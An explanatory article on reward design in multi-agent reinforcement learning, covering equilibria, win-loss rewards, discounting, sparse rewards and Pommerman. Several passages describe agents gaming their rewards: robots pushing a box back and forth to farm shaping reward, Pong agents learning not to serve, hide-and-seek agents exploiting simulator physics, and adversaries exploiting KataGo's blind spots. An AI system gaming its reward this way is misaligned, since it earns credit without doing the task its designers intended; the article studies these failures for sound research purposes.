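# Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Sparse Rewards, Penalties and Win-Loss Signals

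## Rewards when several agents learn at once

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the rule that computes it is called the reward function. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in the same environment, so each agent's actions affect what the others experience. Researchers have used it on board games, poker, video games and fleets of warehouse robots. Reward shaping means changing the reward function, or adding to it, so that agents learn faster or behave differently. This is riskier with several agents than with one, because changing one agent's reward can also change which actions are best for the others.

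### The learning loop

In a simple example, two robots, A and B, have to get a box out of a room. The box is too heavy for one robot, so it moves only when both push in the same direction. The far wall has two gaps, left and right, and a rival robot, C, can block one of them by standing in it. The box needs five pushes to get out. The fifth takes it into a gap, and the attempt fails if C is standing there. An episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the box gets out, the attempt fails or the fortieth step is reached.

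At each step, every robot observes the room and picks an action without knowing what the others will pick. Together, these choices form the joint action, which changes the room. Each robot then receives its own reward and a new observation, and the loop repeats. Over many episodes, a learning algorithm makes each robot more likely to choose actions that led to more reward.

The standard model of this loop is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states (with probabilities for where the game starts), a set of actions for each agent, a reward function Rᵢ for each agent i, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a). The transition function gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agents take joint action a in state s. "Markov" means this probability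 depends only on the current state and joint action, not on earlier history. The reward also depends on the joint action, so the reward A gets for pushing left depends on what B and C did at the same moment.

A policy, written πᵢ, is an agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, usually as a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the agent's rewards over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

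uᵢ = r⁰ + γr¹ + γ²r² + …

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose delivery earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9. At the start of the episode, a box delivered on the fifth step is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, while one delivered on the tenth is worth about 0.39. With γ at 0.99, the two values are 0.96 and 0.91, so the carriers have much less incentive to hurry.

### Best responses and equilibria

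For a single agent the best policy is simply the one with the highest expected return. Among several agents that definition breaks down, because C's best policy depends on where A and B push. What remains well defined is a best response, the policy that gives agent i the highest expected return while everyone else's policy stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies, the condition is

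Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

A Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its choice alone, so two agents may still be able to gain by changing together. Suppose the game is only the last push, with the box at the wall and each robot choosing left or right. If the box is delivered, A and B each get a reward of 1 and C gets −2. Otherwise, all three get 0. If A and B both push left while C stands in the left gap, C would get −2 by moving. Neither A nor B gains by switching to the right alone, because the box doesn't move unless they push the same way. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the box never leaves the room, even though A and B could deliver it by switching together.

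The same game has a better equilibrium for the carriers, in which each robot chooses by tossing its own fair coin. A and B agree half the time and C picks the wrong gap half the time, so the box gets out in a quarter of attempts. If A and B could share one coin, they would succeed in half. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in a survey also titled *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, note that a discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions always has an equilibrium, but may have more than one. In two-agent games of pure opposition, a given agent gets the same return in every equilibrium, but this is no longer true in the game here, which has a third robot.

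Learners can also end up in the worse equilibrium when a better one is available and nobody opposes them. The classic case is the Stag Hunt. In robot terms, A and B can each go to the heavy box, which needs both of them, or carry a light parcel alone. With the numbers that Albrecht and colleagues use, the rewards are:

| | B goes to the box | B takes a parcel |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the box** | 4 each | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
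| **A takes a parcel** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | 2 each |

The robots are in equilibrium if both go to the box or if both carry parcels. Let p be the probability that B goes to the box. A expects a reward of 4p from going there too and 2 + p from taking a parcel, so the box is the better choice only if p is above two thirds. Early in training, the robots act more or less at random, so p is about a half. The box then brings A 2 on average and a parcel brings 2.5. A starts to choose parcels more often, which lowers B's expected reward from the box, so B does the same. This continues until both carry parcels and receive 2 each, even though the reward function correctly gives them 4 each for going to the box together.

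### One environment, three games

Rewards for several agents can be fully shared, zero-sum or mixed. Fully shared rewards are the same for every agent. Zero-sum rewards always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed rewards cover every other case, and game theorists call them general-sum.

With the same walls, box and available actions, the room can be a zero-sum, fully shared or mixed game, depending on the rewards. So far it is zero-sum, because a delivery gives the two carriers, A and B, 1 each and C −2. If a delivery instead gives all three robots 1, the game is fully shared, and C's best response to two carriers pushing left is to stand on the right, out of the way. The game becomes mixed if A and B receive a small penalty for the battery power used in each push, and C is rewarded for getting a parcel of its own out through the left gap. C then gains nothing from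 blocking itself, but it will still be in the way when the box and the parcel head for the same gap.

Even agents designed as a team can be in a mixed game. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes two agents gathering resources, with a small penalty for each step. If both receive the reward for every item, their best plan is to split the field and finish quickly. If each is rewarded only for the items it gathers, an agent can gain by rushing for those nearest its partner, even when the whole job then takes longer. With shared rewards, however, an agent cannot easily tell whether its own action earned the reward (the credit assignment problem).

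Changing who receives a reward can change the equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. In the textbook's version, both get −1 if they cooperate and −3 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −5. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) considers what happens when each player receives the sum of both rewards. With these numbers, each player then gets −2 if both cooperate, −5 if only one defects and −6 if both defect, so mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. By contrast, some additions to the reward that depend only on the state provably leave the equilibria unchanged.

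Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of experiment on the video game Pong, with a separate learning agent on each paddle. Missing the ball always cost a player 1. The only thing they varied was ρ, the reward for getting the ball past the opponent, which ran from +1 (ordinary zero-sum Pong) down to −1 (both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out). After training they counted what the agents did:

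| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Structure | Paddle bounces per point | Frames before the serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | Zero-sum | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | Mixed | 6.9 | 148 |
| 0 | Mixed | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | Mixed | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | Mixed | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | Shared | 655 | 393 |

The shared reward produced long rallies, as intended. Their average length was 655, with a standard deviation of 543, because the agents only sometimes found a way to bounce the ball back and forth almost indefinitely. Rallies stayed short between +1 and −0.5, then grew more than sixtyfold between −0.5 and −0.75.

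The last column shows a side effect. A player has to press a button to serve, and the agents' random exploratory actions alone will press it after roughly 400 frames. At every setting where the reward for scoring was zero or negative, the agents took about that long or longer, which means that they had learned not to serve. If the goal was long rallies, the reward achieved it, but it also discouraged the agents from starting them, because with no positive reward available, a ball in play could only lose them points.

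### Why the environment seems to change

Most single-agent methods assume that the environment is stationary, meaning that the chance of each outcome, given the state and action, doesn't change over time. Suppose B pushes left 30% of the time early in training. A finds that its own left push moves the box 30% of the time. Later, B has learned to push left 90% of the time, so A's left push works 90% of the time. A treats B as part of the environment, so the environment is not stationary for A, even though the rules of the room are the same.

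For agents that learn independently, Albrecht and colleagues express the transition probabilities that agent i experiences as the game's true ones averaged over the other agents' policies, so they shift whenever any of those policies does. Researchers call this non-stationarity, or the moving target problem. It makes old experience misleading. Pushing left mostly fails in agent A's early records, for example, but it may work after the other agents' policies change.

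When agents learn against opponents, the best strategy can keep cycling. If A and B favour the left gap, C learns to guard it, so the carriers learn to go right, and C follows. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) illustrates this with repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player who favours paper teaches the other to play scissors, which becomes a bad choice once the first player adapts. Few proofs therefore guarantee that learning will settle down, and those that exist cover restricted kinds of game, in some cases only two agents with two actions each.

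### The algorithms, briefly

A value estimate is a learned prediction of the return an agent can expect from a state, or from an action in that state. A critic is the part of a learning system that produces these estimates, and a centralised critic bases them on information about the whole game, including things an individual agent cannot observe. A policy-gradient update slightly adjusts the policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected return, which makes actions that turned out better than predicted more probable. In self-play, an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it learns.

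Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the most common policy-gradient method in experiments on reward design. As *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains, PPO limits how far one update can move the policy by clipping the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. In independent PPO (IPPO), each agent's policy and critic use that agent's own observations. Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) keeps the local policies but adds a centralised critic, which is possible because the critic is used only during training.

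In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) compared MAPPO and IPPO on tasks with a shared reward. The two methods performed similarly on StarCraft battles. In five-player Hanabi, a card game where players cannot see their own cards, MAPPO averaged 23.0 points and IPPO averaged 20.8.

### What the designer wants and what training pays

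The task reward states what the designer wants, such as 1 for getting the box out. Most reward functions in practice contain more than that. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, give the usual additive form, in which the agent trains on the task reward plus a shaping term F:

R_shaped(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′)

Designers also subtract penalties for events they want to prevent. A typical reward for robot A might be 1 for delivery, plus 0.1 whenever the box moves closer to the wall or out through it, minus 0.3 whenever A bumps into C. Ignoring discounting, an episode with five rewarded pushes, one bump and a delivery then gives A a total reward of 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2.

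Suppose A and B push the box forward, pull it back, and repeat this for all 40 steps. They collect 0.1 on each of the 20 forward moves, 2.0 in total, and never deliver the box. This earns more training reward than the successful episode but zero task reward. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it would look like an improvement on a chart of training reward.

Penalties are harder to classify, because those that reflect the designer's goal look the same in the reward formula as those that only aid training. If a collision would damage the robots, avoiding collisions is part of the goal, and the final assessment should include the 0.3 penalty. A small penalty for each time step is often there only to discourage delay, and the designer may not care about it once the robots are trained.

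Real reward functions can have many such parts. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026), which trains small language models to work together, uses a reward with eight terms for one of its tasks. The largest weight, 12.0, is on a penalty. The paper uses these terms only to make intermediate progress visible during training, and evaluates the trained agents mainly by whether they completed the task.

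*NormGym* (2026), an environment for testing whether agents keep to social norms, shows why that separation matters. Its sparse version rewards the task result and penalizes collisions and norm violations. The dense version also adds 6, during training only, for a move that shortens the remaining path. On layouts the agents had trained on, this addition helped them reach the destination more often, raising task success from 10.7% to 39.0% for one type of neural network and from 16.0% to 54.7% for another. Joint success, the benchmark's stricter measure, did not improve consistently.

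## Rewarding only the result: win, loss and draw

In a contest, a designer can close the gap between the task reward and the training reward by rewarding only the result. A win-loss reward is zero at every step until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used this reward in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* to train AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by self-play. Its neural network learned to predict the final result z (−1, 0 or +1) from every position in the game.

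### Results, margins and running scores

Some designers give 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, as chess tournaments do. This is the same reward as +1, 0 and −1, rescaled by (z + 1)/2. If every game ends and rewards are not discounted, the best policies are the same under both. Games that could go on forever also need a rule for when to stop and what reward to give. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for an online strategy game in which each player searches for the other's general on a partly hidden map. They stopped any game that reached 2,048 turns and gave both players 0.

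Rewarding the margin of victory instead of the result changes how an agent plays. Suppose a Go program can choose between two moves. The safe one wins by 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 1 point. The risky one wins by 30 points 60% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. Under a win-loss reward, the safe move is worth 0.8 and the risky one 0.2. If the reward is the margin in points, the safe move is still worth 0.8, but the risky one is worth 14, so the program chooses the risky move and wins a third less often, though by more points.

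The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 compares two Go programs in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, maximised its chance of winning and played safe once it was ahead. KataGo, a leading open-source program, also estimates the expected margin and tries to widen it.

A reward based on the running score arrives during the game, as in the Pong experiments, where each point counted as it happened. Suppose a soccer team leads 1–0 near the end, with time for at most one more goal. If it attacks, it scores 30% of the time and concedes 20% of the time. If it defends, it scores 5% of the time and concedes 5% of the time. With a reward of +1 for each goal scored and −1 for each conceded, attacking has an expected reward of 0.1 and defending has 0. But attacking wins the match only 80% of the time and draws the rest, while defending wins 95% of the time. With a win-loss reward of +1 for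 a win and 0 for a draw, the expected reward is therefore 0.8 for attacking and 0.95 for defending.

### What a draw is worth

Scoring a draw as 0 is a choice, and it determines how much risk an agent should take. Suppose the agent can force a draw, worth d, or gamble on an attack that wins with probability p and otherwise loses. The gamble is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so the agent should attack when

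p > (1 + d)/2.

If a draw is worth d = 0, the attack has to succeed more than half the time to be worth trying. If d = −1, a draw is as bad as a loss, so the agent should take any chance of winning, however small. Soccer leagues award 3 points for a win, 1 for a draw and 0 for a loss. On the −1 to +1 scale, that makes a draw worth −⅓, so the attack has to succeed more than a third of the time.

The value of a draw can change which of two programs scores higher. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a champion chess program. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, AlphaZero averages 0.28 per game when draws are worth 0, and −0.44 when they are worth −1. A hypothetical reckless program with 45 wins, 20 draws and 35 losses would average 0.10 and −0.10, scoring below AlphaZero on the first scale but above it on the second.

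Giving both players −1 for a draw also means the game is no longer zero-sum. Two equal agents that always draw get −1 each, while two that attack wildly and split the wins get 0 each on average. Both agents therefore benefit from avoiding draws, so self-play may settle on careless defence. Some environments still use this scoring, such as the bomb-laying game Pommerman, where everyone gets −1 when time runs out.

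To reduce draws and keep the game zero-sum, a designer can instead count a drawn position as a win for one side. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) includes a version of chess in which stalemate, normally a draw, counts as a win. When AlphaZero played itself under this rule at one minute per move, White scored 51.1%, so the change did not give either colour a large advantage.

A single expected score also doesn't show how likely a draw is. A position with a 10% chance of a win, 85% of a draw and 5% of a loss has an expected score of 0.05 when draws are worth 0, and so does one with chances of 40%, 25% and 35%. When draws are worth −1, the first is worth −0.80 and the second −0.20. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method, has predicted the three chances separately since 2019, according to its *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation*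 (2023). This makes it possible to change how the program values draws after training. Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* describes the "contempt" setting, in which the user enters, for example, an opponent rated 400 Elo points lower (a gap at which the stronger player expects to score about 91%), and Leela looks for sharper play to suit.

### How much an agent can learn from one game

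The agent receives one reward for a game of several hundred moves. If the agent wins with probability p, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the variance of that reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the players are even, 0.09 when the agent wins 90% of the time, and about 0.01 when it wins 99%.

The variance of the result limits how much an agent can learn from it. The expected policy-gradient update is proportional to the covariance between the result and the gradient of the log-probability of the moves played. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so the expected update must shrink towards zero as the probability of winning, p, approaches 0 or 1. For example, an agent that loses every game gets −1 whatever it tries, so the results give it no basis for preferring one move to another.

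Evenly matched opponents therefore leave the most room to learn, but they don't guarantee learning, since guessing coin tosses also has the maximum variance and there is nothing to learn from it. Results are also noisy. The standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/n) after n games, so it takes about 10,000 games to tell a 51% player from a 50% one with reasonable confidence.

Self-play automatically gives a model an evenly matched opponent. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card poker game) and a simple negotiation game, with a reward of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of each game. Against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier, the model won 52.3% of games at step 16 and 50.9% at step 384. A second model, trained against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5%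 at step 384. Its progress levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent.

Many games are decided long before they end, and from then on the result only confirms what the critic already predicted. Straka and colleagues trained on the quarter of moves whose estimated outcome differed most from the critic's prediction. In 24-hour tests, agents trained with some moves discarded this way finished 150 to 250 Elo points above agents trained on all of them. Both learned about equally fast per game played, so the gain came from skipping calculations on decided positions and spending the time on new games.

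Win-loss rewards can also be misleading when the players' roles are unequal. If the player who moves first wins 60% of decisive games, its average result is +0.2 and the other player's is −0.2. Rewarding every win with +1 then gives the first player's moves credit for an advantage that came from the rules. Liu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a running average for each role in each game. In this example, a win would count as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without the correction, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

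### Discounting a reward at the end of a long game

A result that lies n steps ahead is worth γⁿ times its face value. Setting γⁿ = ½ and solving for n gives the number of steps over which it loses half its weight:

n = ln 2 / (−ln γ) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − γ)

That is 69 steps for γ = 0.99 and 693 for γ = 0.999. Self-play games of Generals.io last about 730 turns on average, and the cut-off is 2,048. Seen from the opening move, a win is then worth:

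| Discount factor γ | 100 turns away | 730 turns away | 2,048 turns away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.0007 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the discounted returns for winning and losing differ by about 0.001 at the start of an average game, so the critic's errors can easily hide the difference. For the reward to keep at least half its weight over 730 turns, γ must be at least 0.99905.

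Discounting also changes which moves are best, because games vary in length. Suppose an agent is ahead. A careful plan wins 95% of the time and takes 300 turns, while an immediate attack wins 80% of the time and takes 50. Without discounting, the plan is worth 0.90 and the attack 0.60. With γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent attacks and lowers its win rate by 15 percentage points. With γ = 0.999, the careful plan is again the better choice, at 0.67 to 0.57.

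Suppose the agent is behind. A counterattack wins 20% of the time and ends the game in 50 turns, while retreating leads to a certain loss after 300. Without discounting, the counterattack has an expected return of −0.6 and the retreat −1. With γ = 0.99, the values are −0.36 and −0.05, so the agent retreats and gives up its only chance of winning. The choice of scale matters here. If a loss is scored 0 instead of −1, delaying it gains nothing, and the counterattack is better (0.12 against 0). The agent still has an incentive to rush when ahead.

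*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026), a developer's account of the same project, gives both distortions as the reason for setting γ to 1. This is safe in a game that is certain to end, since the return can't grow without limit, but it leaves the agent with no preference between winning now and winning in a thousand turns.

### The case for paying only for wins

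In 2017, Stockfish evaluated a position by adding up hand-designed features, such as the material value of the pieces and the safety of the king, with weights that people and software had tuned. AlphaZero used no such features. Giving up a queen lowered its reward only if it made the final result worse, so it could not earn reward by hoarding pieces and losing. It started from random play and overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips.

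The main argument for a win-loss reward is that the designer doesn't have to know what good play looks like, and the agent can't collect reward for anything but winning. The argument is weaker for AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, which was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. DeepMind (2019) began its training from agents that had learned to imitate human games. It also gave them small extra rewards for following human opening plans, because random play in StarCraft almost never finds a workable strategy.

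Many of the skills that agents learn under such rewards are responses to an opponent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019), agents played hide-and-seek. The hiding team received +1 for each step on which every hider was out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents therefore got a reward at every step, but no reward for using tools. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders began locking the ramps away first. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, moving it while standing on top. The hiders responded by locking every box in place. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed surfing, which shows that agents trained on a simple reward can still find exploits in the environment.

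For years, researchers did not know whether results alone could train an agent to play a long video game. When OpenAI showed a bot for the battle game Dota 2, Irpan (2017) guessed in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that its reward had extra terms, because using only 1 for a win and −1 for a loss "would be insane". OpenAI later trained one Dota 2 agent on results alone, as a side experiment.

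Generals.io now provides a much stronger example. Straka and colleagues trained an agent to play it with ±1 as the only reward. After seven days on four GPUs, the agent won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games on the public ladder and beat one of the two top-rated human players 189 games to 67. The designers did have to make early wins easier to find, because an untrained agent moving at random almost never captures a general 17 or more steps away. They started the first games with the generals 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance as the agent improved.

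Their comparison with a shaped reward suggests that the extra terms mainly speed up training. Across four runs of each kind, the shaped agents led by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours, equivalent to winning about 70% of games against agents trained only on the result. After 48 hours the lead was 90 points, or about 63%. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much experience as these runs. The researchers expect the gap to keep narrowing, but they did not run the comparison that far. Shaping would still have been the better choice for a team with one GPU and two days.

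Liu and colleagues used games to train language models to reason better. Self-play raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight mathematics and reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, although none of the games involved such questions. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games raised the average to 39.7%. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, produced most of the gain, reaching 43.4%. Models with more prior training gained less: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rose from 23.9% to 25.9%, and a model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning system rose from 60.4% to 61.8%. An agent can play poker optimally without being any better at algebra, so the win rate cannot replace a direct test of reasoning here.

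Robotics has begun to use similarly simple rewards. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) describes training a humanoid robot's soccer policy with a single objective, to score, against recent versions of itself. Over 140 years of simulated play, the policy learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, with no separate reward for any of these skills. Skild then transferred it to a real robot. However, the policy built on a model that had already learned from human videos and demonstrations. Skild gives no match results and no comparison with a shaped reward, so it is unclear how much the simple objective contributed.

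### Winning without playing soundly

A policy that beats its own past versions may have learned only what is needed to beat them. Straka's first Generals.io agent, trained on far less experience, learned to attack constantly. This strategy took it into the top 100 on the ladder, but players who knew how to defend and build up an advantage could beat it.

Even superhuman Go programs can have this problem. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs. The adversary let KataGo build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then surrounded and captured the ring. The same method worked on other leading programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

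In a two-player zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any opponent if the players swap sides. KataGo's 97% loss rate therefore shows that its policy was far from equilibrium, at least in positions that rarely came up in its training.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its self-play training, so they attacked the resulting versions. They also ran nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each one. A program gets stronger with more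 search, measured here in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before a move:

| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 version) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
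| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did help. After training on the ring positions, KataGo defended well against the original adversary, and the attack listed at 81% in the table won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 positions per move. Blocking a known attack took little effort, but a slightly different ring, which a human would handle in the same way, worked again. The adversary that made the long, thin ring needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim.

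Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. An agent that trains only against itself may never face play that exposes its weaknesses. If so, the fault lies more in the choice of opponents than in the reward. The adversaries were trained only to win, and they found the weakness because their target was fixed. KataGo's objective included the margin of victory, but this did not protect it.

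DeepMind had already changed AlphaStar's training opponents for this reason, having concluded that "playing to win is insufficient." It trained a league of agents in which the main agents were trained to beat all the others, while "exploiter" agents were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, which then had to learn to fix them. This takes a lot of computing power. In the nine-round Go experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

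Newer self-play agents have faced people who were looking for such weaknesses. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, trained an agent for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, for a few thousand dollars. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the agent beat Niemeijer, the four-time world champion, by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that the agent's strategy was fixed and could probe it from game to game. But twenty games against one expert are a much weaker test than training a program to find a weakness, which took hundreds of GPU-days in Go.

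KataGo lost a public match in July 2026. The Chinese news site 观察者网, in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He won the deciding game by avoiding fights and securing territory, with no sign of the ring trick. The match measured how large a handicap the best human needs in ordinary play. It does not show how the current KataGo would fare against a newly trained adversary.

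## Why agents fail to learn from rare, late or misleading rewards

In self-play, every decisive game has a winner, so it provides some successful play to learn from. A team trying to complete a task, or an untrained agent facing a competent opponent, has no such guarantee and can fail thousands of times in a row. Researchers usually attribute these failures to sparse rewards, a label that often covers three separate problems needing different remedies.

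A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. A delayed reward arrives long after the action that earned it. A deceptive reward favours small changes in behaviour that lead away from the best policy. Each can occur without the others. A scratch card's reward is sparse but immediate. If a heating controller is rewarded every minute for the room's temperature but its radiators take half an hour to warm up, its reward is delayed without being sparse. In the Stag Hunt, both robots are rewarded immediately in every round, but the rewards push them away from the heavy box (4 each) and towards the parcels (2 each).

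More training helps when rewards are sparse, because the agent eventually succeeds by chance. A discount factor closer to 1 helps when rewards are delayed. Neither solves the problem when rewards are deceptive, and more training may even reinforce the agent's mistake.

### When several agents have to get it right together

Suppose n robots must all push a box the same way at the same step, and each picks the right push with probability p. If they choose independently, the chance that all of them get it right is pⁿ. With five actions to choose from at random, p is 0.2:

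| Robots | Chance that all push correctly | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.0000001 | about 9.8 million |

If n robots must each make k correct pushes in a row, and each push is independently correct with probability p, the team succeeds with probability pⁿᵏ. Two robots that need five pushes each therefore have the same chance of success as ten robots that need one each.

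Each robot also learns very little about its own action. A correct push earns a reward only if the other n − 1 robots push correctly too. With ten robots, each with a chance p = 0.2 of pushing correctly, that happens about once in two million tries. The same formula means that progress is fast once it begins. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance that all ten robots push correctly rises to 1 in 1,024.

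In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) measured how performance falls with team size in Connector. In this grid puzzle, each agent draws a path to its own target without crossing the others' paths, and the team wins only if every agent connects. They trained agents with IPPO, using a reward of 1 for each connection and a penalty of 0.03 for each step an agent stayed unconnected. Teams of three on a small grid won about 91% of the time, teams of ten on a larger grid 39.3%, and teams of 23 on the largest grid 0.6%. Much of that fall could come from requiring every agent to connect. If each of 23 agents connected 80% of the time, independently of the rest, the team would also win about 0.6% of its games (0.8²³). A team can therefore have a win rate near zero even when its agents are individually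 quite competent.

### Pommerman: surviving your own bomb

Pommerman combines rare, late and misleading rewards. Four agents start in the corners of an 11 × 11 board, behind indestructible rigid walls and wooden walls that bombs can destroy. At each step an agent moves in one of four directions, stays put or places a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later, and its flames spread along the row and column, killing any agent they reach, including the one that placed the bomb. Agents play either as a free-for-all or in two teams of two, and a game lasts at most 800 steps. Bombs are the only way to clear a path or attack an opponent, so an agent usually has to survive several of its own before it reaches an opponent.

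Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how likely a randomly moving agent is to do that. An agent that has just placed its only bomb has nine moves left before the explosion and five actions to choose from each time. That makes 5⁹ = 1,953,125 equally likely sequences of actions. To count how many end in the flames, let N(c, t) be the number of sequences that put the agent on cell c after t steps. Then

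N(c, t) = the sum of N(b, t − 1) over every cell b and action that lead from b to c.

Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it is, so it counts as another way to stay put. On an open board with no bomb, for example, two steps give 25 possible sequences. Five of them end where they started (staying put twice, or stepping out and back in any of four directions), a 20% chance. An agent that starts on a bomb can stay there until it moves off, but can't step back on, so that cell needs a separate count. The chance of death is the number of nine-step sequences that end on a cell in the flames, divided by 5⁹.

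On a typical starting board, the four agents had a 38%, 38%, 39% and 46% chance of being killed by their own bomb if they moved at random. Random moves tend to cancel out, which leaves the agent close to its bomb. The chance drops to 16% in the best case, the middle of an empty board, but real games have no such boards. In the worst case that Gao and colleagues describe, the agent places a long-range bomb at the closed end of a corridor, and only one of the 1,953,125 possible move sequences is safe.

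The risk of dying grows with each bomb. If one bomb kills the agent with probability x, the chance of surviving k of them is (1 − x)ᵏ. It is not unusual for an agent to need eight bombs to reach an opponent. If each bomb has a 40% chance of killing the agent, it survives all eight with probability 0.6⁸, or about 1.7%. Even if the chance is 16%, it survives only about a quarter of the time. Survival alone earns nothing under a win-loss reward, because the opponents are still alive.

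The calculation assumes that the agent moves at random and nothing else on the board moves. It therefore describes the start of training, before the agent has learned to step away from bombs.

### Why agents stop placing bombs

In Pommerman, an untrained agent learns never to place a bomb. This is worse than acting more or less at random, which it would continue to do if the reward were only sparse. Suppose a loss gives −1, a draw gives 0 and the opponents stand still. An agent that never bombs always draws and gets 0, while one that places a bomb without knowing how to escape loses about 40% of the time. Training therefore makes bombs less likely, which is the right change for an agent that can't escape them. But without placing bombs, the agent can't practice escaping them, so bombing never becomes worthwhile.

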